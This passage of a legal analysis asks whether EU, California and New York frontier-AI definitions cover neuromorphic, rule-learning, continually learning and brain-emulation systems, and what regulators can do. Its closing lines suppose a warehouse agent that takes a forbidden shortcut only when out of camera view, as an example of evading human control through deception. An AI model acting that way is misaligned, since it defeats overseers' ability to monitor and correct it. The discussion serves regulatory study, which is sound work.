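The California and New York laws may cover the whole composite system more easily than EU law does. They define an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of *system*, so they largely lack the EU's distinction between the two. An attorney general could argue that the company has one model, trained on twelve data sets that are broad when taken together, and could add up the compute used for all twelve networks.

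The company could reply that each network also fits that definition, and that the acts do not specify whether to examine each network or the whole system. It could also argue that if every assembled system counted as a model, an ordinary app built on a frontier language model might itself be a frontier model. That objection has less force because the acts put their duties on companies that train frontier models, and most app makers do not train models. A California court, which must construe the act liberally, might therefore accept the attorney general's reading.

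### Systems that learn programs or rules

Some systems learn by searching for a program or rule that fits their examples, without adjusting numerical parameters. In inductive logic programming, for instance, a developer might supply facts about many families, such as that Ann is Ben's parent, Ben is Cara's parent and Ann is Cara's grandparent. The software tries candidate rules until one fits every family, and the result is a rule anyone can read: a person's grandparent is a parent of one of their parents.

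A large collection of such rules, or rule base, is probably an "AI model" in the EU sense. Burden and colleagues quote a definition under which a model is an abstraction of part of the world, "parametrised or not", and is usually trained from data. Under the OECD's 2019 text, a model could also be based on human expertise. A rule base fits Sun and colleagues' broad definition if it does the system's reasoning. Only their practical definition requires trained parameters, and they limited it to neural networks.

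Another objection rests on Recital 12 of the Act, which concerns AI systems rather than models and excludes software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The exclusion does not cover a learned rule base, because software found the rules, even if people chose the examples and the vocabulary.

Hand-written rules are harder to classify because the same recital includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques used to build AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are separate from the guidelines on general-purpose models, list expert systems, inductive logic programming and search as examples. They also mention early medical expert systems, which used hand-written rules and knowledge supplied by doctors to draw conclusions about a patient's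 symptoms.

One way to reconcile the two parts of the recital is to ask whether the software reaches conclusions that nobody wrote down. A payroll program that multiplies overtime hours by a fixed rate only carries out instructions, whereas a medical expert system may combine twenty rules to reach a diagnosis that no doctor entered for that combination of symptoms.

The Commission's examples do not follow this distinction consistently. Chess programs based solely on minimax are not AI systems, according to Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025). Such a program looks several moves ahead and assumes that its opponent will always make the best reply. It uses search, which is on the Commission's list of AI techniques, to find moves that no programmer specified. Privacy World says these programs are excluded because they do not evolve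 through data or experience, but neither do traditional expert systems. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), the guidelines seem to include complex human-written rules and exclude basic ones without a clear reason.

A hand-written program that only carries out instructions almost certainly falls outside the EU's model rules, because it would be strange for software to count as an AI model if no product built on it could count as an AI system. A very large expert system might be covered, since Article 3(63) does not require training, but it would have to perform a wide range of tasks competently.

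### Whether a search for programs is training

The compute rules are poorly suited to learned programs. A search that produces readable rules may update no parameters, so its total under the narrow count for the 10^23 FLOP threshold could be zero even if it ran for a year on thousands of machines. The Commission could then treat the system as general-purpose only based on its abilities.

The broader count for systemic risk includes computation that improves a model before deployment, a description that fits a search for better programs. The developer could still argue that most of a search through logical rules doesn't count, because the Act counts floating-point operations and such a search consists mostly of comparing and rearranging symbols. The state laws also count integer operations, so they would include more of this work.

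A system that searches for a new program each time a customer gives it a problem does much of its computation after release. That computation looks like use rather than training, and the thresholds do not cover use.

In the American states, the developer could argue that its system was never "trained" on a data set, although in ordinary language software that improves by fitting examples has been trained on them. It could cite the European Commission, which lists inductive programming among methods that use encoded knowledge "Instead of learning from data". That classification would be weak evidence in an American court, and it would not fit a system that had found its rules in millions of examples.

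### Agents that contain no general-purpose model

Recent work on AI agents under EU law mostly assumes that an agent contains a language model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the vast majority of agents use one to call tools. If a company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose AI model, the law regulates both the model and the agent, which is a system, and the two companies can have different duties.

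Nannini and colleagues also note that general-purpose models are the only models the Act regulates as models. If an agent contains no such model, nobody has duties under Chapter V for it. The company that sells the agent may still have duties because of how the agent is used, for example to screen job applicants.

The European Commission writes that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". That is true of an agent built on a language model, but only the definition of an AI system would apply to the twelve networks. The Commission says that agents "typically" contain such a model, and describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. In April 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly'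 as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

That category would not include the twelve networks either. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a general-purpose AI model. A system can therefore serve many purposes without meeting the legal definition.

Nannini and colleagues advise companies to list what their agent does, which data and other systems it uses, and whom it affects before considering its architecture. This is good advice for duties that depend on use, but a company still has to examine the architecture to learn whether Chapter V applies, because two agents with identical abilities can have different legal status if only one contains a general-purpose AI model.

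## Neuromorphic hardware, brain-like learning and brain emulation

People call AI systems "brain-like" for three reasons, and each raises a different legal problem. Neuromorphic chips may not perform the kind of operation that the laws count. Systems that learn as animals do may never finish training, so there is no obvious point at which to add up their training compute. A brain emulation gets its abilities from a scan, so its developer could argue that nobody trained it. The EU definition can probably cover all three, because it depends on what a model can do. The state laws are harder to apply, especially to emulations.

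### Chips that do not use ordinary arithmetic

An ordinary AI chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, even when most of the inputs are zero. In a spiking network, each artificial neuron keeps a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to and starts again. Each receiving neuron adds the strength of that connection to its own total. *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics* (2026) counts each of these additions as one synaptic operation. Connections that carry no spike require no additions, which is why neuromorphic chips can use so little power.

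Analogue circuits can multiply and add without representing numbers in digital form. A memory cell can store a weight as its conductance, so that a voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the weight. Currents that meet in a wire then add together.

The EU's thresholds count floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines one as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers typically store such a number as "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base", much as 320,000 can be written as 32 × 10^4. A spiking chip that only adds whole numbers therefore performs no floating-point operations, and neither does an analogue circuit.

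A court might resist that conclusion because it would let developers of ordinary models escape the thresholds by training with whole numbers. The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", but this only settles how to count floating-point operations of different precision. The Commission itself doesn't apply the definition literally. "Assignment" would literally include every time a computer stores a floating-point number, but the Commission's formula for language models leaves those out.

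The wording in California and New York, "integer or floating-point operations", covers a spiking chip's whole-number additions but not obviously an analogue current.

### One machine, six totals

Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic machines, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses (connections between neurons) and uses at most 2,600 watts. It may no longer be the largest, because Chinese researchers said in 2025 that their Darwin Monkey was (Pereira, 2025, *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*). A German system with 656,640 cores now runs at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*).

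Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses and 240 trillion neuron operations per second. Suppose a developer trains a model on it for a year at full speed, using only whole numbers. The total depends on the counting convention:

| What the developer counts | Total for the year |
|---|---|
| Floating-point operations only | 0 |
| Ordinary operations that would use the same energy | 4.8 × 10^21 |
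| One operation per synaptic event | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Synaptic events plus neuron operations | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| Operations an ordinary network would need for the same job | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| The machine's peak rating, 20 quadrillion operations per second | 6.3 × 10^23 |

The energy conversion comes from *TS-SNN* (2025), which estimates that a multiplication plus an addition uses about as much energy as five spiking additions. The fifth row uses a formula in *Synchrony-Gated Plasticity with Dopamine Modulation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025):

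synaptic operations ≈ firing rate × time steps × multiply-and-add operations in the equivalent ordinary network.

If a tenth of the neurons fire at each of four time steps, the spiking network performs 0.4 synaptic operations for every multiply-and-add. The developer would then divide the number of synaptic operations by 0.4 and double the result to count multiplications and additions separately. The peak rating comes from Flaherty's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world's largest neuromorphic computing system*.

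Researchers have no single convention for counting operations that a regulator could adopt. *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics* leaves neuron updates out of its main energy figures because synaptic operations usually dominate, but including them raises Hala Point's total by more than 60%. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) treats spiking additions as a kind of FLOP. *SpikeOPD* (2026), which presents a spiking language model, combines spiking additions and ordinary multiply-and-adds into one total, but warns that they use different amounts of energy.

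Only the peak rating puts the model above 10^23, the compute part of the Commission's rule of thumb. It would do so even if the hardware ran at half speed, the rate of use the Commission assumes in its examples. No convention brings the model near the state threshold, which would take about 160 years to reach even at the peak rating. For now, the choice of unit matters mainly for the EU's lowest threshold, where the Commission can look at a model's abilities instead of its compute.

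Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) go further in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, calling compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems. Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a 3-billion-parameter language model with about 73 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia H100. But that figure describes running a finished model, and the thresholds don't count the compute used for that. Moving a language model trained on ordinary chips to NorthPole doesn't change its training compute, and the model still generates language. Their argument would be much stronger for a chip that made training far more efficient.

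### Computers made of living cells

Some computers contain living neurons. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) describes a 20-unit rack in Singapore, built around technology from the company Cortical Labs, that uses about 25 watts per unit. The rack contains 16 million human neurons, according to *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026).

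The European Commission has considered such machines only in its guidelines on the definition of an AI system. An AI system must be "machine-based", and the Commission wrote in February 2025 that biological or organic systems qualify "so long as they provide computational capacity". It kept the sentence in the July 2025 version. The state laws could cover these cultures more directly, because they apply to any "engineered or machine-based system" that meets the rest of their definition of an AI model, and people engineer the cultures for a purpose.

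Neither text provides a way to count computation done by living cells. The cells perform no integer or floating-point operations, so only the software around them would count toward a threshold. Nobody has shown that a cell culture of this size can do a wide range of tasks, so for now it falls outside the definitions anyway.

### Systems that never stop learning

A system running on ordinary chips can also learn as a brain does. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that most of the human brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life by predicting sensory input and finding out which actions work. He says a much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and pain, which signal to the learning part how well things are going. Developers could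 copy this design by combining a general learning algorithm with a set of drives they write.

Such a system would meet several of the conditions fairly easily. It would learn partly by self-supervision, and its developer would clearly want general output. If it spent its time among people, it would probably learn to talk. Under the state laws, its experience would also have to count as a broad data set, as with the simulated agent described earlier.

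Deciding when to apply the definitions is harder. Suppose a company sells a robot that can barely hold a cup, and after a year in a customer's workshop it can talk, repair engines and keep the accounts. On the day of the sale it is not a general-purpose AI model, because the EU definition requires a model that "displays" significant generality. A year later it probably is one, although the company has done nothing since the sale. The state definition might fit the robot from the start, because a machine that can learn almost anything is "adaptable" even before it has learned much.

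The robot might still use too little compute to fall under the state laws. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain at its tasks. Thirty years of learning at that speed would take about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's lower threshold but less than 1% of the state threshold.

The EU's definition of an AI *system* covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the European Commission explains as self-learning that changes a system's behavior while people use it. The definition of a general-purpose AI model has no such phrase. But the Act defines training data as data used for "fitting its learnable parameters", without specifying when this happens, so the data the robot learns from in the workshop could count as training data. The words "prior to deployment"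 in recital 111, mentioned earlier, suggest otherwise.

Even if later learning counts, it may not all belong to one model. Suppose the company used 9 × 10^24 FLOP before release, and 1,000 robots then use 2 × 10^21 FLOP each to learn in different workshops. If the company combines what they learn into one model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. If the robots don't share what they learn, the total for each robot stays at about 9 × 10^24. The company could also argue that the learning in the workshops was its customers' work, which the Commission does not automatically treat as part of the same model.

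The state rule raises a similar question, because it counts later reinforcement learning that "the developer applies" to a foundation model. A developer could argue that it applied nothing after the sale and that the robot kept learning on its own. The state could answer that the developer wrote the learning algorithm and left it switched on. The state could also argue that intended compute counts, so a plan for years of learning could bring the developer under the law from the start.

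Continual learning also makes safety tests go out of date. Kashif and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of a system's connections that change over a given period. For example, a chip that changes 2 million of its billion connections in an hour has a rate of 0.2%. A sudden jump in the rate could prompt an inspection. Monitoring the rate could show that a system is learning but not what it has learned, and a robot might pick up a dangerous skill with very few changes.

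### How far brain emulation has progressed

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulations, which only have to produce the same outputs as a brain, from emulations, which have to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

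To build one, researchers record a living brain's activity, then preserve the brain, slice it thinly and photograph the slices. Software traces the neurons and their connections to produce a wiring map, or connectome. Researchers have complete maps only for very small animals, as this summary of the findings of Zanichelli and colleagues shows:

| Animal | Wiring map | Largest share or number of neurons recorded at once |
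|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half of the nervous system |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of adult brains | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% |
| Human | About one cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in patients |

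They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Most recent progress concerns flies. In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The nerve cord carries signals to and from the body, so the map makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. At a conference in November, researchers presented a model that links such a map to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles, according to the Chinese news article *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). When the digital fly turned, some of its neurons showed activity like that of a living fly.

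The company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a virtual body that walked and groomed itself, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model's connections never change, so the simulated fly can't learn or form memories.

Lifelike behavior is weak evidence that an emulation works. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a fly's body and trained a separate network to translate between them. The result walked like a real fly, but the trained network produced the walking, since a worm's brain has no instructions for legs. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found similar shortcuts in many of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September, and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies".

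### Whether an emulation is "trained"

A working model needs more than a wiring map, which shows how many connections join two neurons but not exactly how strong or fast they are. As Mineault explains, researchers copy some values from the map, take others from earlier studies or guess them, and fit the rest to data. In one fly model from 2024, every neuron had the same settings, and the researchers found a single number by trial and error to convert connection counts into strengths.

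The fitted values matter most under the state laws, which require a foundation model to be "trained on a broad data set". Adjusting thousands of values until a model reproduces recorded brain activity is training in the ordinary technical sense, but adjusting one value hardly is. If an emulation copied everything from the scan, its developer could argue that it was not trained at all. Even a fitted emulation would have been fitted to recordings of a single brain, which is a narrow data set unless a court considers what the brain was doing when it was recorded.

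An attorney general could respond that a human brain has decades of broad experience, and that the acts don't specify who must do the training. This wouldn't establish that the compute threshold is met, because a living brain doesn't perform integer or floating-point operations.

However, processing the scan would take a great deal of computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 × 10^21 bytes. If the tracing software performed 100,000 operations per byte, it would use 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the state threshold. A court that regarded copying a brain as training would have a good reason to count these operations. In the EU, they might also count toward the systemic-risk threshold, because the Commission includes a broader range of computation.

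An emulation that could form memories would keep learning as it ran. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would use between 8 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If all of that computation counted as training, one emulation would reach the state threshold in 9 to 120 years. A developer that ran many copies and combined their memories could reach it much sooner.

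Whether a brain emulation meets the design condition depends on why someone made it. A company that emulated a skilled engineer to sell the engineer's labor would clearly want general output, while one that copied a fly's brain to steer drones would not. The hardest case is a family that pays to preserve a dying relative, because they want that particular person back, and the emulation would have the person's general ability even if no one designed for it.

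EU law avoids most of these difficulties, because Article 3(63) doesn't expressly require training or a particular intention. A working human emulation could talk, reason and learn new jobs, so it would clearly display generality. Its developer's best argument would be that it isn't an "AI model", because copying a brain is not obviously machine learning or one of the logic- and knowledge-based approaches described earlier. But under recital 12, AI techniques "include" these two groups, which leaves room for others.

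### Stolen weights and incident reports

The state rules on safety incidents also refer to training. Counsel Stack's copy of the California act and the New York State Senate's text of its act both define a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that "is adjusted through training" and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A developer must report unauthorized access to these weights, or their theft or modification, if it results in death or injury.

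Suppose an emulation somehow qualified as a frontier model because its developer had fitted some of its values to recordings. Thieves then steal only the file of connection strengths copied from the scan, and someone dies as a result. The developer would not have to report the theft under the rule on model weights, because training did not adjust those strengths and so they are not "model weights" as the statute defines them. The developer would still have to report a death caused by loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk, since those rules don't mention weights.

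An analogue chip's weights may not count as "numerical" because the chip stores them as physical properties. Engineers can measure these properties and record them as numbers, but a thief might take the chip without doing so. A court would probably not make the developer's duty to report the theft depend on whether the thief had measured the weights.

The rule could cover more than usual when a system keeps learning. If a saboteur deliberately taught the workshop robot to ignore people in its path, and the robot then injured someone, the saboteur would arguably have modified its weights without authorization, even without breaking into a computer. The developer might have difficulty proving what had happened, because the robot's ordinary work would also have changed its weights every day.

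## What regulators can do about a system outside the definitions

Only legislators can rewrite the definitions in these laws. The European Commission can change its interpretation of the EU definition within a few months. A new interpretation might settle whether the definition covers a general agent that doesn't use language, but it can't make a narrow model general-purpose. State agencies in California and New York can do little more than recommend changes. A system outside the definitions may still have to meet EU rules that depend on how it is used, and its developer may be liable for harm it causes.

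The table compares the EU's options for the simulated agent described earlier and for a model that only designs proteins.

| Step | Time needed | Simulated agent | Protein-design model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the guidelines | Just under three months in 2025 | Could confirm that it is general-purpose | Little effect, because its tasks are too narrow |
| Designate one model as posing systemic risk | No fixed period | Adds the upper-tier duties, if the agent is general-purpose | None |
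| Change the systemic-risk thresholds | Up to six months for objections, after drafting | Can move it into or out of the upper tier | None |
| Amend the Act | About eight months for the 2026 amendments | Could cover it expressly | Could cover it expressly |

### Revising the guidelines

The European Commission began consulting on its guidelines on 22 April 2025 and approved them on 18 July. It showed a version to the member states' representatives before approving them, but did not need a vote in the European Parliament. It plans to review the guidelines when experience or new technology requires it, and may then amend or withdraw them.

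A revision could add movement to the kinds of output in the rule of thumb, or give an example of an agent that qualifies as general-purpose without language. The Commission can already treat such an agent as general-purpose because of its abilities, but a published example would help because the developer could no longer assume that an agent falls outside the definition just because it fails the rule of thumb.

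But the guidelines can't go beyond Article 3(63). If the Commission wrote that "language" includes protein sequences, the protein-design model could meet the rule of thumb. Its developer could still argue before the Court of Justice that the model does not perform a wide range of tasks.

### Designating a single model

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk, which moves it from the Act's lower tier to the upper one. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The official text of *Article 52* limits this power to "a general-purpose AI model", so the Commission can't use it to bring other models into the lower tier.

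This power is most useful for general systems whose training compute is low or hard to count. In the worked example, the agent exceeded 10^25 FLOP only if acting counted as training. The Commission could avoid that dispute by designating the agent. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Prighter, include the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. They also allow the Commission to estimate compute from the estimated cost, time or energy of training. That would help with an analogue chip, although energy use would understate the computation done by a very efficient one.

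The European Commission also mentions a model's number of users and its access to tools as criteria. An agent that operates laboratory equipment might qualify because of its access to tools, even if it had few customers. Its provider would have to comply as soon as it learned of the decision and wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

### Changing the thresholds

The Commission can also change some parts of the Act through delegated acts, which are measures it adopts under powers given by the legislators. Article 51 requires it to use them to update the systemic-risk thresholds when necessary and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It could, for example, add a test of how well agents operate unfamiliar machines, and an agent that can't answer a written question might then count as one of the most advanced models.

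The Commission could also raise the compute threshold as leading models grow. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text of 27 July 2026, and the simulated agent exceeds it slightly, at 1.04 × 10^25. If the threshold rose, the agent would fall below it, and the Commission would have to designate the agent or show by other means that it was among the most advanced.

After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more months. The act takes effect only if neither objects. Article 97 lists the provisions that give the Commission the power to adopt these acts, and Article 3, which contains the definitions, is not among them.

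### How long an amendment takes

The Parliament and the Council can change any part of the Act, and they amended it for the first time in 2026. The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April, but a dispute over the list of regulated products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), the Council approved the text on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July.

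The process took about eight months, which is fast for the EU. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Legislators were trying to postpone the rules on high-risk uses before those rules took effect on 2 August. A proposal to redefine general-purpose AI models would probably have no such deadline, and it could reopen the arguments of 2023.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did not amend Article 3(63). Its only changes to Article 3 were a new definition of "safety component" and two definitions of company sizes. It also left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged.

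They did have other kinds of AI in mind. A new Annex XIV sorts AI systems by technology, so that the organizations that certify high-risk systems can specify which kinds they are competent to assess. It has separate codes for symbolic AI, for systems that "learn from their environment" and for emerging technologies, including agents. The code for systems that learn from their environment comes under a heading that excludes general-purpose AI systems. This exclusion only puts general-purpose systems under a different code, so it doesn't rule out that a system that learns this way could be general-purpose.

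The Commission can add codes to Annex XIV by delegated act as technology changes, but it lacks that flexibility for the definition in Article 3(63). The Act's yearly review may not lead to a change in the definition either, because it covers only the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. A wider evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 under Article 112.

### Recommendations in California

An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed California's Attorney General to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power in response to opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology must report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions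 of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

"Foundation model" is not on that list, although its definition contains the conditions on data and design that are hardest to apply to systems without language. The department could avoid this problem by recommending that the definition of "frontier model" no longer depend on the term. The Legislature could ignore the advice, and even if it agreed, a change would probably not take effect before January 2028, since SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January.

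*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the bill's compute thresholds from 2027. The agency could not have changed the rest of the definition.

### Rulemaking in New York

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the RAISE Act, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. The New York State Senate's text of the act gives the office no express power to redefine terms, and a separate section limits the act to frontier models. The office could probably issue a rule that an agent's recorded experience is a "data set", since that would interpret words already in the act, but a court might reject the interpretation. The office could not remove the requirement for a broad data set.

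From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the act. Unlike the California department, it can recommend changes to any definition.

The office may also be able to learn about some systems the act doesn't cover. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office could ask a company with a covered language model to list its other large models. The company might object that the act applies only to frontier models. A startup whose only large model was an agent outside the definition would not have to file a statement.

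### Why American agencies need explicit authority

If Congress defines frontier models, an agency's power to adapt the definition will depend on what Congress expressly allows. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's interpretation matters only as far as it persuades them.

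*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. A federal statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term only loosely. In 2010, the department adopted a rule that covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011, a court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's interpretation reasonable. Today, a court would choose whichever of the two interpretations fit the statute better, unless it found that Congress had implicitly let the department define the term.

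Suppose Congress copied the states' definition of a foundation model and told an agency to set reporting rules, without authorizing it to define terms. If the agency then decided that an AI agent's experience counts as a "data set", a court would once probably have accepted this as a reasonable interpretation of an unclear phrase. Now the agency would have to convince the court that its interpretation was the better one.

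Congress can direct an agency to define a term, much as President Biden's executive order did with the Department of Commerce. But an agency that can only update a compute threshold might not be able to respond to a breakthrough that makes compute a poor measure. American export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem in the 1990s and early 2000s. They used a limit on theoretical operations per second, which the government raised repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

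Congress could give an agency power broad enough to cover systems outside the definitions, but that law could face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing how much Congress can leave to agencies. Even a clearly authorized rule can take from several months to several years, and White House review often adds several more months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause. In October 2023, for instance, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day waiting period for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

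All of this concerns federal agencies and statutes. State courts have their own rules on how much weight to give an agency's interpretation, so *Loper Bright* does not determine what New York's office can do.

### EU rules that depend on use

Most of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they contain a general-purpose AI model. Most of its bans on harmful practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, have applied since February 2025. The rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, education and border management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses without new legislation (European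 Commission, 2025).

These rules cover some systems that cannot meet the state definition of a foundation model. The 2026 amendments expressly provide for high-risk systems built without training a model, and apply the data-quality rules only to those systems' test data. A hand-written expert system that screens job applicants could therefore be high-risk.

A general agent could be covered because of how its provider describes it. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A company that sold the simulated agent for "any job" would then have to comply with the high-risk rules from December 2027. It could avoid this by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions and advertising, without making the agent less capable.

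The rules for warehouse robots will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, which includes forklifts, out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger workers, but not if it only finds efficient routes.

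A developer may have fewer duties if it sells only the trained network and another company builds the high-risk system. The two companies must then agree in writing on the information and technical access the second company needs to comply. The Act exempts developers who publish components under an open-source license from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A developer whose open model falls outside that definition therefore avoids both the written agreement and the duties in Chapter V.

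A company can also avoid the high-risk rules by lawfully selling one unit of a system before the relevant date. It can then generally keep selling the same design without complying until it makes a significant change.

### What use rules and liability leave uncovered

The EU's high-risk rules, unlike its upper-tier duties for models, do not require anyone to assess a model before it has a particular use. The provider of a high-risk system mainly considers the risks from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. If a company sold the simulated agent only for warehouse work, it would have to consider whether the agent might injure someone, but probably not whether it could help make a chemical weapon.

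Biological models may have no regulated use. The AI Act does not apply to models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. However, a company that built Evo 2 into a diagnostic product might have to meet the rules for medical devices.

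General liability law applies to all these systems. The AI Act leaves EU consumer-protection and product-safety law in place, and New York's act preserves people's rights and remedies under other laws. A worker injured by the warehouse agent could sue its developer for damages whether or not the agent was a frontier model, which gives the developer a reason to test the agent carefully.

An injured person can usually sue only after the harm, and generally has to prove what caused it. Proving the cause may be harder if the developer never had to write a safety framework or report earlier incidents. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A startup with no revenue could not pay for an accident that caused $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters that the frontier laws are meant to prevent.

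## Other ways to define the covered class

If legislators want safety duties to apply to unusual systems before an accident happens, they need a different definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in 2024, sorts the possible elements of a definition into technical inputs (such as training compute), capabilities, risk, novelty to regulators, and deployment context. Facts about deployment, such as the number of users, are rarely enough to define a class by themselves because they show too little about a model's dangers. Legislators could also define the covered companies instead of the covered models.

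The table applies an example of each approach to the simulated agent in the earlier worked example, which had 20 billion parameters and used about 10^25 FLOP.

| Basis of the definition | Example | Does it cover the simulated agent? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs | Data, self-supervision and size in Executive Order 14110 | Uncertain, because the agent learned only from rewards | Inputs are an indirect sign of danger |
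| Capabilities | Performance test in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 | Probably not, because the usual benchmarks require language | Abilities are hard to measure, especially before training |
| Risk | A 2026 model bill on product liability | Yes | It also covers many ordinary models |
| Novelty to regulators | American law on new chemicals; no frontier AI law | Yes, until regulators understand it | Someone must decide what is new |
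| The company | Proposed threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending | Only if its developer spends enough | It misses dangerous models from small companies |

### Technical inputs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 is known mainly for its compute thresholds, including the lower one for biological models. It also contained a general definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which listed five features:

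- it is "trained on broad data";
- it "generally uses self-supervision";
- it has "at least tens of billions of parameters";
- it is "applicable across a wide range of contexts";
- it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The first three are technical inputs. The Stanford paper on foundation models used a similar phrase about self-supervision, in parentheses, to describe common practice. The executive order includes it in a list joined by "and", so it looks like a requirement, but the word "generally" is ambiguous. The simulated agent could be an exception if the word describes the class as a whole, but it doesn't qualify if the word describes each model.

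The agent fits the rest of the definition better. The order refers to "broad data", which avoids the argument over whether an agent's experience is a "data set", and the agent's 20 billion parameters probably count as "tens of billions". An agent that runs laboratory equipment might also help a non-expert make a chemical weapon, which is one of the order's examples of a dangerous task. Another is evading human control through deception, which doesn't require language. For example, a warehouse agent could learn to take a forbidden shortcut only when it was out of view of the cameras.

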